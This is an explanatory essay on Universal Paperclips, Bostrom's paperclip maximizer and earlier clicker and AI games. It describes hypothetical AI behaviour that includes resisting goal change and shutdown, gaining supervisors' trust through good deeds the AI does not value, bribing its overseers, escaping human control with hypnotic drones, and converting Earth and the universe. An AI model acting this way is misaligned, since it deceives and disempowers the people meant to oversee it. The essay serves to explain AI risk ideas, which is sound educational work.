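# Universal Paperclips and other games that teach about AI risk

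## The paperclip thought experiment and clicker games before 2017

*Universal Paperclips* is a free browser game that the designer Frank Lantz released on 9 October 2017. The player plays as an artificial intelligence that makes paperclips, at first one click at a time, and the game ends when the AI has turned the whole universe into paperclips. Lantz took the story from a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the form from incremental games, a genre of mostly free browser games in which a number goes up and the player spends it to make it go up faster.

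### Bostrom's paperclip machine

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) is about superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He calls the paper "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas". Only two of its sentences are about paperclips, and they make little sense without the surrounding argument.

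Bostrom warned against picturing a superintelligence as a very clever person, because its motives could be unlike a human's. Few people are willing slaves, but a machine could have serving humanity as its highest goal and no wish to be free. He argued that its only goal could also be "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that it would resist any attempt to change that goal.

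Suppose an agent has the top goal X and considers turning itself into an agent that wants Y. It judges this option, like any other, by how much X will result. An agent that wants Y will produce less X, so the original agent keeps its goal, whether or not X is sensible. Bostrom used the argument mainly as reassurance that a machine that starts out friendly to people would stay friendly. He limited it to agents with a definite, clearly identified top goal. Humans have many competing drives and may have no top goal at all.

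Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might well have no rival in power, since it would plan better than anyone and could invent technologies that nobody else had. It could kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference. Locking it in an isolated computer might not contain it, because even if it could only exchange text with its handlers, it might convince them to let it out.

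In the last step, a well-meaning team of programmers gets the goal system wrong, and the machine ends up with paperclips as its top goal. It then transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities".

Nobody in this story is wicked, and the machine works exactly as built. Bostrom used it in 2003 to show that great ability does not bring good goals with it, so a lot depends on the goal a superintelligence starts with. People later disputed what the story was first meant to say. The choice of paperclips helps because readers would start arguing about war or cancer if the machine were built to win wars or cure cancer. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry by various authors, explains that hardly anyone would build a paperclip machine and that the goal carries little emotional weight.

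A paperclip maximizer (the usual name for Bostrom's machine) could be clever enough to understand fully what its programmers had meant and still have no reason to act on it. Bostrom suggested that people could ask a superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request, which would lower the risk from clumsy wording. That only helps if the machine's goal is already to do what people intend.

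The paper is weaker on how the mistake would happen. Bostrom did not describe the error, and he recommended an explicit top goal without showing that builders could install one. He still thought that superintelligence could help against other dangers, such as nanotechnology weapons, and favoured developing it "with great care, as soon as possible".

### Misalignment, orthogonality and instrumental convergence

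Writers on AI risk use three terms for the ideas in this story. *Misalignment* means that an AI pursues goals that differ from those its makers or users want. If a company wants software to solve its customers' problems but scores it on how short the phone calls are, the software may learn to hang up, which meets the goal it was given but not the company's.

The *orthogonality thesis* is Bostrom's later name for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Suppose two machines are equally capable, but one is devoted to a particular person's welfare and the other to making paperclips. If the thesis is right, making the second machine more intelligent will make it better at producing paperclips but won't make it care about the person. The thesis is about whether such a machine is possible, not whether anyone is likely to build one. Those who doubt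 it tend to think that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see that paperclips are not worth sacrificing a planet for. Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to be better than humans at moral reasoning, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning, so the main disagreement is over whether knowing the right answer makes an agent want to act on it.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different final goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, imagined a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The program might take over all of Earth's resources to build more computers. A paperclip maximizer would have just as much use for those resources. In a later version of his paperclip story, Bostrom added that the machine would prefer a world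 without humans, since they might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had listed such sub-goals in 2008 as "basic AI drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone specifically counteracts them. His list also includes keeping one's goal unchanged.

The claim is most convincing when the goal has no upper limit. An AI designed to make as many paperclips as possible can always use another factory, which would be of little use if its goal were only ten paperclips.

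### Games about a number going up

The game designer Alexander King set out what makes a game incremental in 2015, in Tuts+'s *Numbers Getting Bigger*. He gave three features:

1. The game has at least one currency or number.
2. The number rises at a set rate, with little or no effort from the player.
3. The player can spend the number to raise the rate at which it rises.

Scholars have adopted the list. Schmalzer starts from it in *The Ontology of Incremental Games* before turning to *Universal Paperclips*. Players also call these games "clicker games", because many begin with repeated clicking, or "idle games", because the number keeps rising while the player is away. King preferred "incremental", arguing that the endless growth matters more than the player's absence.

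The third feature produces most of the growth. Suppose a machine costs 10 cookies and bakes one cookie a second, and the player spends every cookie on more machines. Earning the next machine takes ten seconds with one machine, five with two, and one with ten. If the price stayed at 10 cookies, the player would own roughly 90,000 machines after two minutes. Designers therefore raise prices steeply, so that each new kind of machine takes about as long to reach as the last one, or longer, even as the numbers climb into the trillions.

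Clicker games began as parodies of online role-playing games. Games such as *EverQuest* (1999) kept subscribers busy killing rats to gain a level, then stronger monsters to gain another, with each level taking longer than the one before. In 2002 Eric Fredricksen released *Progress Quest*, in which the player creates a hero who then fights, collects equipment and gains levels without any further input. Deterding (2019), in *Cookie Clicker*, explains that many designers thought games were fun because players master a challenge, and that such parodies removed the challenge to show that what remained was hardly a game. People played *Progress Quest* anyway, and *2017*, an essay from the newsletter 50 Years of Text Games, recounts how fans swapped tips on the best starting characters and left their heroes running in a background window all day.

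### Cow Clicker and arguing through rules

By 2009 Facebook had games built on the same treadmill. In Zynga's *FarmVille* the player buys plots of land, harvests and sells the crops, and uses the money to buy more plots. At its peak the game had 80 million players. Ian Bogost, a video game scholar and one of Zynga's loudest critics, responded in July 2010 with the Facebook game *Cow Clicker*. He made it for a seminar at New York University and wrote most of the code in three days.

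The player had a pasture with one cow and could click the cow once every six hours to earn one "click". Friends could add their cows to the pasture, and they then also earned a click whenever the player clicked. Players could spend a currency called Mooney, which they could buy with real money, to skip the six-hour wait or get a fancier cow. Bogost later charged about 20 dollars' worth of Mooney for a cow that was just the original facing the other way.

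*Procedural rhetoric* is Bogost's term for making an argument through a game's rules rather than its words, and *Cow Clicker* is a good example. The player waits six hours, sees the offer to skip the wait, and can infer without being told that Facebook games sell relief from a delay their makers created. The rule about friends similarly shows how these games treat friends as a resource, and the backwards cow shows what the money buys.

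The argument did not have the effect Bogost had planned. By September 2010 more than 50,000 people were playing, which dismayed him. In 2011 he announced a "Cowpocalypse" and let players pay to delay it, and they paid 700 dollars in total. When the cows vanished that September, one player complained that the game was no longer fun, and Bogost replied that "it wasn't very fun before". Some players kept clicking the empty spaces where the cows had been.

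Deterding gives several reasons why people stayed. Many were in on the joke, others enjoyed the company of people discussing the game's absurdity, and some clicked as a cheeky protest. This partly defends Bogost, since a player who clicks ironically has understood him. It also shows a difficulty with making an argument through rules, because designers can't control why people follow them. Players can enjoy a system without accepting, or even noticing, the criticism built into it.

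*Cow Clicker* is an odd ancestor for the genre because, as Deterding points out, it had no progress loop. An expensive cow earned no more clicks than the free one. It therefore lacks King's third feature and, on a strict reading, is not an incremental game. Lantz noticed this early. In *50 Years of Text Games*, he recalls telling Bogost how to make the game more interesting and more fun, and Bogost replying, "no, that's the point, Frank."

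### Cookie Clicker, Kittens Game and the pull of progress

Other designers closed the gap from 2013 onwards. *Candy Box!* opens with a counter that gains one candy a second, and the player can eat the candies or throw them away. A player who saves enough of them meets a candy merchant and then discovers an entire adventure. *Kittens Game*, where the player runs a village of kittens, and *Cookie Clicker*, by the French artist Julien Thiennot, came soon after. According to *50 Years of Text Games*, these games settled on a two-part formula. Upgrades made the number rise faster, so the player had to decide which to buy first, and new currencies or rules appeared at milestones, so the growth seemed to be leading somewhere.

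In *Cookie Clicker*, the player clicks a large cookie to bake one cookie, then spends cookies on cursors that click automatically, and later on grandmas, factories, banks and spaceships. Deterding found that even with every upgrade bought, his factories and banks produced at least ten times as many cookies as his own clicking. When he wrote about the game, he was baking about 62 sextillion cookies a second, after 8,432 hours with it open or running in the background.

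In Tuts+, King offered two explanations for why people keep playing clicker games. He compared the games to a Skinner box, the chamber in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner rewarded animals for repeating an action. He also argued that people hate losing what they have, and in these games the main number never falls. Both explanations are plausible, but King argued by analogy and ran no test. Deterding put more weight on the sense of progress, curiosity about what comes next, and skill. Players of *Cookie Clicker*, for example, write formulas and guides for choosing upgrades and compete to reach a given total fastest. Deterding acknowledged that his only evidence tying these motives to the game's design was his own thousands of hours with it, so the reasons people keep playing are less certain than jokes about addiction suggest.

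### Endgame: Singularity, an earlier game with an AI as the player

*Endgame: Singularity*, a free strategy game, put the player in the position of an AI before Lantz did. A programmer who goes by Evil Mr Henry wrote it in August 2005 for the first PyWeek, a contest to make a complete game in the Python programming language within a week. *Endgame*, an entry in the free-game wiki Libregamewiki, lists a version from May 2005, but that date is probably an error because the entry also says he wrote the game for PyWeek.

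In *Endgame: Singularity* (Evil Mr Henry, Bordelon, Reid and colleagues, 2005), the player is a new AI, which the manual says was "created by accident through a logic error with recursion and self-modifying code". The AI starts at a single base in North America and must escape first its computer, then the world and finally the universe. Its two resources are computing power, which it uses to do jobs for money, and money, which it uses to buy more computing power. It can also use computing power for research, which leads to better-paid jobs, better concealment and bases away from Earth, where some of the later research must be done.

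Each base has some chance of being discovered by humans. According to Libregamewiki, a discovery can raise the suspicion of one of four groups: the intelligence community, scientists, the news media or the general public. Suspicion fades with time, but if it reaches 100% in any group, humanity hunts down the AI and the player loses. The player wins by researching "apotheosis", in which the AI leaves physical reality behind.

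The game's loop of computing power and money comes close to King's definition, and a reviewer in 2008 found the runaway growth chilling. The game also shows instrumental convergence, since the player grabs resources and avoids shutdown from the first minute. But its AI lacks the arbitrary goal that is the stranger half of Bostrom's idea. It wants to survive and transcend, which is roughly what a person in its place might want, so a player can sympathise with it.

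### Why the genre suited the story

A clicker game gives the player an arbitrary goal. Players of *Cookie Clicker* know that the cookies are worth nothing outside the game. King observed in Tuts+ that most games have meaningless goals and that incremental games merely make this obvious. Lantz made the arbitrary goal central to his own game. In an interview quoted in 50 Years of Text Games, he said that a player is an intelligent person and yet "completely and utterly entranced by this arbitrary goal to make paperclips". For an hour or two, the player is a mild case of the orthogonality thesis, mild because the player has other goals and can stop playing, while Bostrom's machine has no other goal.

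The rules also produce instrumental convergence. A player who wants only cookies ends up owning factories, banks and spaceships, and would buy much the same things if the counter showed candies or paperclips. Bostrom's original story goes from a programming mistake to factories in space in two sentences, without the steps between. An incremental game fills in those steps. Each purchase looks reasonable given the last one, and the player progresses from single clicks to astronomical numbers.

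Bogost called *Cookie Clicker* one of the first games for computers, rather than people, to play. King found this odd because so many people played it, but the description fits a clicker game in which the player takes the role of a computer.

Parts of Bostrom's story were harder to fit into an incremental game. In most such games, nobody opposes the player, the player cannot lose, and the number can rise forever. Bostrom's machine starts out among people who could still interfere with it, and it will eventually run out of matter to turn into paperclips. Lantz therefore had to add humans whose trust the AI needs and a universe with a fixed amount of matter.

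## The first stage of the game: making paperclips under human supervision

*Universal Paperclips* opens with a counter at zero and a single button, "Make Paperclip". Each click makes one paperclip. For the first few minutes the player seems to be running a small business. The first clear hint that the player is a machine comes at 2,000 clips, when the message "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification enabled" appears.

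Humans supervise the AI throughout the first of the game's three stages. Both the stage and human control end when the player releases the HypnoDrones. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, this stage takes three to five hours at a relaxed pace, though a player who knows the game well can finish it in under an hour.

### Wire, price and demand

The AI sells its paperclips to the public and spends the money on wire. 50 Years of Text Games reproduces the screen after the AI has made 37 clips. The AI has sold eight of them at 25 cents each, so it has 2 dollars and 29 unsold clips. Each clip uses one inch of wire, which leaves 963 inches of a 1,000-inch spool. The next spool costs 16 dollars, so a clip contains 1.6 cents' worth of wire and sells for almost 16 times as much.

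The price of wire goes up and down, so careful players stock up when it is low. The Universal Paperclips Wiki gives 13 dollars as the lowest price for a spool and advises buying below 20.

The player sets the price of clips with two buttons, "lower" and "raise". At 25 cents, the screen shows public demand of 32%. A lower price raises demand, so clips sell faster, but it doesn't speed up production. The best price therefore depends on output. The player should charge less if unsold clips pile up and more if the stock keeps running out.

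Marketing raises demand at any price. The first upgrade costs 100 dollars, and each further level helps less. In the wiki's example, a player can charge 35 cents per clip at marketing level 5 and only 39 cents at level 7. A critic in the online magazine Vice found that raising demand beyond what the machines could supply caused constant shortages, which cut the AI's income.

A player who spends badly can end up with no wire, no clips to sell and no money. The game then offers a project called "Beg for More Wire", described as "Admit failure, ask for budget increase to cover cost of 1 spool". Using it reduces Trust, the resource that limits the AI's computing power, by one point. As in most incremental games, the player can't lose, but here that is because the AI's supervisors buy it more wire and trust it a little less afterwards.

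### AutoClippers and MegaClippers

The first AutoClipper costs 5 dollars, which is what 20 clips earn at the opening price. It makes clips without the player clicking, and the money from those clips can buy more AutoClippers. This loop defines an incremental game, and here the supply of wire and the demand for clips slow it down.

The player speeds up the loop with *projects*, which are one-off upgrades. Four of them raise the output of AutoClippers by 25%, 50%, 75% and 500%. These percentages add together, so a fully upgraded AutoClipper makes 7.5 times as many clips as a basic one. The wire upgrades compound instead, so a spool grows from 1,000 inches to 1,500, then to 2,625, 5,250, 15,750 and finally 173,250. The last wire upgrade becomes available when a spool costs 125 dollars. With it, the wire in a clip costs less than a tenth of a cent even at that price, and the player can stop worrying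 about wire.

A player who owns 75 AutoClippers can unlock the MegaClipper, which is 500 times as powerful as a basic AutoClipper. The first one costs $500, 100 times the price of the first AutoClipper, so each dollar buys five times as much output. By the end of the stage, the AI makes millions of clips a second.

### Processors, memory and creativity

At 2,000 clips the player gains a second economy, in which the AI improves itself. It starts with one processor and one unit of memory. Processors determine how fast the AI thinks. They produce *operations*, which the player spends on most projects. Each unit of memory holds 1,000 operations, and a project's operations must all be in memory at once, so memory limits how large a project the AI can attempt. MegaClippers require 12,000 operations, which normally takes 12 units of memory, and the HypnoDrones require 70,000.

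One of the first projects worth buying is Creativity, for 1,000 operations. After that, whenever the memory is full, the idle processors produce creativity, a separate resource used for poems, mathematics and advertising. This complicates the choice between processors and memory, because new memory starts out empty and the AI produces no creativity until it fills up.

Hilary Lantz, a software designer and Frank Lantz's wife, worked out the equations for the game's growth. Anyone can read them in a browser, because the game runs on plain JavaScript. 50 Years of Text Games prints the function that runs each time the player adds a processor. With p processors, it sets the speed at which the AI produces creativity to:

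log10(p) × p^1.1 + p − 1

Doubling the number of processors from 10 to 20 multiplies the speed by about 2.5. With 10 processors, log10(p) is 1 and p^1.1 is about 12.6, so multiplying them and adding 9 for the rest of the formula gives a speed of about 21.6. With 20 processors, log10(p) is about 1.30 and p^1.1 is about 27.0. Their product is about 35.1, and adding 19 gives a speed of about 54.1.

The extra comes from the first part of the formula, since p − 1 on its own only slightly more than doubles. Each processor contributes about 2.2 units of speed when there are 10 of them and 2.7 when there are 20. The advantage is modest and shrinks as the AI grows. Going from 20 processors to 40 multiplies the speed by about 2.4. The formula gives the player a steady reason to want more processors, but it would not produce a sudden explosion of intelligence.

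Quantum Computing, which requires five processors, lets the player gain operations without waiting for slow hardware. The player buys up to ten photonic chips, the first for 10,000 operations and each later one for 5,000 more, and then clicks a button to gain bonus operations. With luck, these can briefly push the total above what the memory normally holds, so a player can buy the HypnoDrones with 60 or 65 units of memory instead of 70. The total can also fall below zero, and at minus 10,000 operations the player can buy a hidden project that restarts the game.

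### The stock market and the strategy tournaments

Selling paperclips does not bring in enough money for the largest purchases. Once the AI has 8 Trust, the player can spend 10,000 operations on Algorithmic Trading. The player then deposits money, chooses a level of risk, and leaves the AI to buy and sell shares. After a few upgrades, the investments earn so much that the player no longer depends on paperclip sales for money, although the AI still needs its supervisors.

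The AI can also use this money to buy other companies' share of the market. Hostile Takeover costs 1 million dollars, gives the AI control of its biggest rival, and multiplies public demand by five. Full Monopoly costs 10 million dollars and multiplies demand by another factor of ten. Each purchase also adds a point of Trust. In Lantz's rules, commercial success only makes humans trust the AI more, though a supervisor might reasonably worry about a machine that is buying up its industry.

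Upgrading the trading system requires *yomi*, a resource named after the Japanese word for reading, as in reading an opponent's mind. The player earns it by running tournaments, each of which uses 1,000 operations. Every tournament has a grid of payoffs for two players who each choose between move A and move B. *Machine Learning Simulator*, a browser game based on *Universal Paperclips*, has the same tournament panel with the instruction "Pick strategy, run tournament, gain yomi".

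The payoffs change from one tournament to the next. In the MetaFilter discussion *Play as an AI who makes paperclips* (2017), one player enjoyed being offered a choice between opera and football, a standard game theory example about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. The player first complained that the uneven scoring made the best strategy random, then realised a minute later that the point was to look at the payoff grid and pick a strategy that suited it.

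The player can buy seven strategies, for between 15,000 and 32,500 operations each. GREEDY goes for the largest possible payoff. BEAT LAST makes the best reply to the opponent's previous move, and TIT FOR TAT copies that move. The wiki ranks BEAT LAST first, GREEDY second and TIT FOR TAT last. TIT FOR TAT does well in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses whether to cooperate or betray, and copying rewards cooperation and punishes betrayal. In Lantz's tournaments, the moves A and B have no fixed meaning, so copying the opponent doesn't consistently reward or punish anything.

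Yomi measures how well the AI can predict other minds. The player can use it to improve the AI's investments, and needs 3,000 yomi for the monopoly and 15,000 for world peace.

### How Trust works

Operations, creativity, money and yomi all grow faster as the player accumulates them, but Trust limits this growth. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, the combined number of processors and units of memory cannot normally exceed the AI's total Trust. The AI starts with 2 Trust, which its first processor and first unit of memory use up.

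Trust limits how many processors and units of memory the AI can have. The function that adds a processor requires the AI to have some Trust but doesn't subtract any, so each new point allows one more processor or unit of memory for the rest of the stage. A few projects do use up Trust. A player already at the hardware limit can still buy them, but then can't add more hardware until Trust exceeds the amount already installed.

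The player must put each point of Trust into either processors, for speed, or memory, for capacity, and mistakes are hard to undo. With 100 Trust, 70 units of memory leave room for 30 processors. A player who has added far more processors than that may be unable to hold the 70,000 operations that the HypnoDrones require. The only remedies are to earn more Trust or to spend 100,000 creativity on a project that lets the player allocate the points again.

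The simplest way to earn Trust is to make paperclips. After the first 2,000, the AI gains a point at 3,000 clips, then at 5,000, 8,000 and 13,000. These are Fibonacci numbers, in thousands, so each milestone is the sum of the two before it. If F(n) is the nth Fibonacci number, counting from 1, 1, 2, 3, the AI reaches T Trust after 1,000 × F(T + 1) clips. This is how many clips the player would need if production were the only source of Trust:

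| Total Trust, including the first two points | Paperclips needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 89,000 |
| 20 | 10.9 million |
| 25 | 121 million |
| 30 | 1.3 billion |
| 35 | 14.9 billion |
| 100 | 573 sextillion |

The ratio between neighbouring Fibonacci numbers soon settles at about 1.6, so each further point of Trust takes about 1.6 times as many clips as the last, and a tenfold increase in the total brings slightly fewer than five new points. Early on, upgrades multiply output so quickly that points keep arriving, but later production can't keep up. The player needs 100 Trust to release the HypnoDrones. Earning that much by making clips alone would take 573 sextillion clips. At a million clips a second, that is about 18 billion years, longer than the universe has existed.

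An AI that only does its job well will therefore never earn enough Trust to escape, so the player has to find something else that humans want.

### Cures, world peace and other ways to earn Trust

Projects supply another 66 points. The first six projects give one point each and require relatively little creativity. The AI writes a limerick for 10 creativity, then learns to understand human language for 50. It works on music for 100, in a project whose description quotes "Daisy, Daisy", the song that the computer HAL sings in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also studies two real geometry problems, one about cutting up cubes and one about packing spheres, and finally the endless regress of "I think you think I think".

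Humans see a machine that writes poems and does mathematics, and several of these projects later help it sell or make more paperclips. Learning language leads to a better advertising slogan, music leads to a catchy jingle, and the work on cubes leads to the 500% improvement in AutoClippers.

Next comes Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which costs 500 creativity, 20,000 operations and 3,000 yomi. Lantz took the name from a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about AI risk. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In the game, working this out earns a single point of Trust and leaves the AI's goal exactly as it was. Like Bostrom's machine, the AI now understands human wishes without sharing them. It does find a use for the knowledge, because this project unlocks the four benefits for which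 humans give the most Trust:

| Project | Cost | Trust gained |
|---|---|---|
| Male Pattern Baldness | 20,000 operations | 20 |
| Cure for Cancer | 25,000 operations | 10 |
| World Peace | 30,000 operations and 15,000 yomi | 12 |
| Global Warming | 50,000 operations and 4,500 yomi | 15 |

The requirements and rewards are partly a joke. Curing baldness takes fewer resources than curing cancer and earns twice as much Trust, so the player has every reason to cure baldness first. The joke also has a serious point, which is that Trust depends on what pleases people rather than what does them the most good.

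These four projects account for 57 of the 100 points, and the player realistically needs them. Someone who skipped them but otherwise played efficiently would have to make about 160 quintillion clips, which would take roughly five million years at a million clips a second.

The critic in Vice observed that peace and a stable climate matter to the player only because they earn Trust. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, the four projects also make the AI's investments more profitable. The screen has counters for clips, money, wire, operations, creativity and yomi, but none for human welfare. When the AI cures cancer, the game reports it in a single line of the message log, along with the 10 points of Trust and the rise in share prices.

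Lantz uses what Bogost calls procedural rhetoric, conveying the AI's indifference to people through the game's rules instead of stating it. The player has a target of 100 Trust and a list of good deeds, each followed by a number in brackets, and most players will look at the number. *Universal Paperclips Bot*, a script by a player called metanomial that plays the game automatically, shows how little the good deeds matter to anyone trying to win. It checks which projects it has the resources for and selects the first one it finds. It doesn't use the descriptions, so it selects world peace and a better AutoClipper by the same rule.

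The benefits are nevertheless real within the story, where people no longer die of cancer and wars have stopped. An AI that truly cared about people might do the same things in the same order, so the supervisors could not tell from these good works whether the AI cared about people. The game is more persuasive on this point than it is about supervision, because Lantz gave the supervisors nothing to do except hand out Trust. Nobody investigates the AI or refuses an offer, whereas humans in *Endgame: Singularity* grow suspicious and can hunt the AI down. A player who believes that real supervisors would look more closely has no reason to change their mind after playing *Universal Paperclips*.

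### Gifts to the supervisors

Even after the player has bought every project, the AI usually has less than 100 Trust. Once it has 85 Trust and has made 101 million clips, a new project appears called "A Token of Goodwill...", described as "A small gift to the supervisors". It costs 500,000 dollars and earns the AI one point of Trust. The player can then give another gift for 1 million dollars, and another for 2 million, with the price doubling each time until Trust reaches 100.

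In the wiki's guide to an efficient game, the player makes 196 million clips, which gives 26 Trust including the first two points. Projects add 66, and one project on the way to the HypnoDrones uses up a point, leaving 91. Nine gifts bring the total to the required 100. The first gift costs $500,000 and the last $128 million, for a total of $255.5 million. A tenth gift would cost $256 million and let the player stop at 121 million clips.

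The player could manage without the gifts, whereas the cures and world peace are practically compulsory. Earning nine more points from production would take 14.9 billion clips in total, 76 times as many as in the guide's plan. At a million clips a second, that takes about four hours, which is tedious but possible. Most players who have come this far will want to use bribery as a shortcut, since their investments have left them with a fortune and nothing better to spend it on.

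The wiki advises players to spend all their money on gifts at this point, because money is about to become irrelevant. The supervisors therefore sell the last of their control for money that immediately becomes useless. The player can know this, but nothing in the game suggests that the supervisors do.

### Releasing the HypnoDrones

The HypnoDrones develop from the game's marketing upgrades. A better slogan improves marketing by 50%, and a catchy jingle doubles its effect. The next project is Hypno Harmonics, which uses "neuro-resonant frequencies to influence consumer behavior" and consumes 7,500 operations and one point of Trust. This is a small step from a jingle, and a player who has bought every marketing upgrade so far will probably buy this one too.

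Hypno Harmonics then unlocks the HypnoDrones project, which requires 70,000 operations and is described as "Autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". The drones don't raise demand or output. They only unlock another project, "Release the HypnoDrones", which requires 100 Trust and has the description "A new era of trust". Lantz had used almost the same words, after "Human values, machine intelligence", to describe Coherent Extrapolated Volition, an earlier project that studied what people want. Releasing the drones takes away people's ability to insist on what they want.

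Until now, each point of Trust has given the AI a little more computing power under human supervision. The player spends the final 100 on a project that frees the AI from needing human permission. The player could instead let the AI go on selling paperclips in a peaceful world without cancer, and the critic in Vice mentions players who did. But few other projects remain by then, and this one is the obvious choice for anyone who wants the number of paperclips to rise much faster.

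Pressing it wipes out any remaining Trust and begins the second stage, in which money, customers and supervisors no longer matter. The game's code tracks this change with a variable called humanFlag, and metanomial's script labels the period when humanFlag is 1 the "Free-will era". Once humanFlag is 0, adding a processor uses up a "swarm gift", a reward from the AI's own drones, so the AI no longer needs human trust to grow.

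## The later stages: converting the Earth and then the universe

Releasing the HypnoDrones removes the panels for money, marketing and sales, and stops production. To start making clips again, the player has to complete six projects that use a total of 205,000 operations. One of these, Tóth Tubule Enfolding, is a "technique for assembling clip-making technology directly out of paperclips". From then on, the AI spends paperclips to build its machines. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, it starts with every clip it made in the first stage, including the ones it sold, though the game doesn't explain how it got those back.

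### Turning the Earth into wire

Harvester drones gather matter, wire drones turn it into wire, and factories turn the wire into clips. A counter labelled "Available Matter" starts at 6 octillion grams (6 × 10^27), which is within 1% of the Earth's mass.

The slowest type of machine limits how fast the player can make clips. On a screen reproduced in 50 Years of Text Games, the player has 2,296 harvester drones, 1,060 wire drones and 18 factories. The harvesters collect 4.8 quadrillion grams of matter a second, but the wire drones produce only 1.3 quadrillion inches of wire, so 144.7 quadrillion grams of matter have piled up. This player needs more wire drones. A wire drone costs 6.4 trillion clips and a harvester 36.5 trillion, because the price of each type rises with the number already built.

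The machines also need electricity. A solar farm produces 50 megawatts, a drone uses 1 and a factory uses 200, so every factory needs four solar farms. The player on that screen has 179 farms producing 8,950 megawatts, and the machines use 6,956. If they needed more than the farms and batteries could supply, the machines would all slow down. A project called Momentum makes them keep speeding up while they have full power, and they are now running at 757% of their normal rate.

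Even so, the harvesters would need about 39,000 years to gather the rest of the planet. Early upgrades make drones and factories 100 or 1,000 times as effective. The most powerful factory upgrade is Self-correcting Supply Chain, which requires 50 factories and costs 1 sextillion clips. After that, each new factory multiplies every factory's output by 1,000, so adding four factories multiplies it by a trillion. A similar upgrade for drones becomes available at 50,000 drones, after which the player soon uses up the rest of the Earth.

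The player can take any machine apart and get back all the clips used to build it. The wiki recommends scrapping the harvesters once there is nothing left to harvest and using the clips to build wire drones, then scrapping most of those to build factories.

### The swarm

The swarm gifts that replace human Trust come from a project called Swarm Computing, which the player can buy for 36,000 yomi once they have 200 drones. It adds a slider with "Work" at one end and "Think" at the other. Drones assigned to "Think" gather no matter and make no wire, but they occasionally produce a gift, which the player can exchange for a processor or a unit of memory. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, the wait for a gift ranges from less than a minute to over two days, depending on the number of drones and the position of the slider.

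The drones can also stop cooperating. If they are thinking when the matter runs out, they may get bored, and the player has to spend 10,000 creativity to entertain them the first time and 20,000 the next. If one type of drone outnumbers the other by more than 1.5 to 1, they become disorganised, which takes 5,000 yomi to fix. These problems are minor, but they give the player a first experience of managing machines that don't always do what the AI wants.

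One project in this stage has no effect on production. For a million creativity, the AI continues the limerick it wrote to earn Trust, with the line "If is follows ought, it'll do what they thought". The line plays on the philosophical distinction between how things are and how they ought to be. The AI would have done what its makers had in mind only if they had built it as they ought to have.

The stage ends with a project called Space Exploration, once no matter is left on Earth. It requires 5 octillion clips, 120,000 operations and 10 million megawatt-seconds of stored electricity. With the power surplus on the screen described above, charging the batteries would take about 84 minutes, so most players will want more solar farms first. The project then dismantles whatever the AI still has on Earth.

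### Half of the doublings happen on Earth

The universe in the game contains enough matter for 30 septendecillion clips, or 3 × 10^55. Starting from one clip, the total has to double log2(3 × 10^55) ≈ 184 times to get there. The game's figures fit a rate of about one clip per gram of matter. At that rate, using up the Earth takes the first 92 doublings, and the rest of the universe takes:

log2(3 × 10^55 / 6 × 10^27) ≈ 92

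A player who has just converted the Earth is therefore halfway through the doublings, with 5 × 10^27 times as many clips still to make. The table shows where some other events fall, assuming that the AI immediately turns any matter it reaches into clips. The figure for the release of the HypnoDrones comes from the wiki's efficient game.

| Event | Total clips | Doublings since the first clip |
|---|---|---|
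| The AI begins modifying itself | 2,000 | 11 |
| Release of the HypnoDrones | 196 million | 28 |
| The Earth is used up | 6 × 10^27 | 92 |
| "Universe explored" stops showing zero | 3 × 10^41 | 138 |
| 1% of the universe explored | 3 × 10^53 | 178 |
| The end | 3 × 10^55 | 184 |

Human supervision takes up several hours of a relaxed game but only the first 28 doublings.

In the third stage, the screen shows the percentage of the universe explored to twelve decimal places. The player sees only zeros until the figure reaches 0.000000000001%, or one part in 10^14. By then, the AI already has enough matter for 50 trillion Earths' worth of clips, and about 46 doublings remain. The next 40 doublings take the figure to 1%, and fewer than seven more take it to 100%.

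The critic in Vice describes a friend who watched the figure stay at zero for a long time, then climb to 1% and then 20% over a few hours. Lantz has said that players come to feel exponential growth, and they probably feel it most when watching this figure. The doubling time varies, though, depending on how the player designs the probes and how a later war goes.

### Designing the probes

The AI explores space with von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves. They are named after John von Neumann, a mathematician who studied self-copying machines. Each probe takes 100 quadrillion clips to build. The player launches the first ones by hand, and they then multiply on their own. Another screen in 50 Years of Text Games shows 2,385 probes launched and 77.6 octillion descendants.

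The player uses yomi to buy points, called *probe trust*, and divides them among the probes' abilities. Self-replication makes new probes, and hazard remediation protects them from dust, junk and radiation. Three other abilities determine how fast the probes build factories, harvester drones and wire drones. How fast the AI gains access to new matter depends on the product of the last two, speed and exploration. Ten points split evenly between them give a product of 25, a split of nine and one gives 9, and putting all ten in one gives zero.

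The player never has enough points. The wiki recommends six in hazard remediation and at least four in self-replication, so that probes multiply faster than hazards destroy them. A player with fewer than ten points may have to keep launching replacements by hand. With 20 points, a reasonable design has seven in replication, five in hazard remediation, two in each kind of production, and one each in speed and exploration.

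According to the wiki, players can set factory and drone production to zero for most of the stage once their fleet of probes is large. The probes then copy themselves and explore instead of adding to the AI's means of making paperclips.

### Value drift and the supervisors' problem

Some probes stop sharing the goal of making paperclips. The game calls this *value drift*, and these probes become Drifters. Every time the player raises probe trust, the message log shows "WARNING: Risk of value drift increased".

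On the screen showing 77.6 octillion descendants, 8.8 octillion probes have been lost to hazards, 5.9 octillion to drift and 1.16 octillion to combat. About 7.6% of all the probes have therefore been lost to drift, five times as many as to combat.

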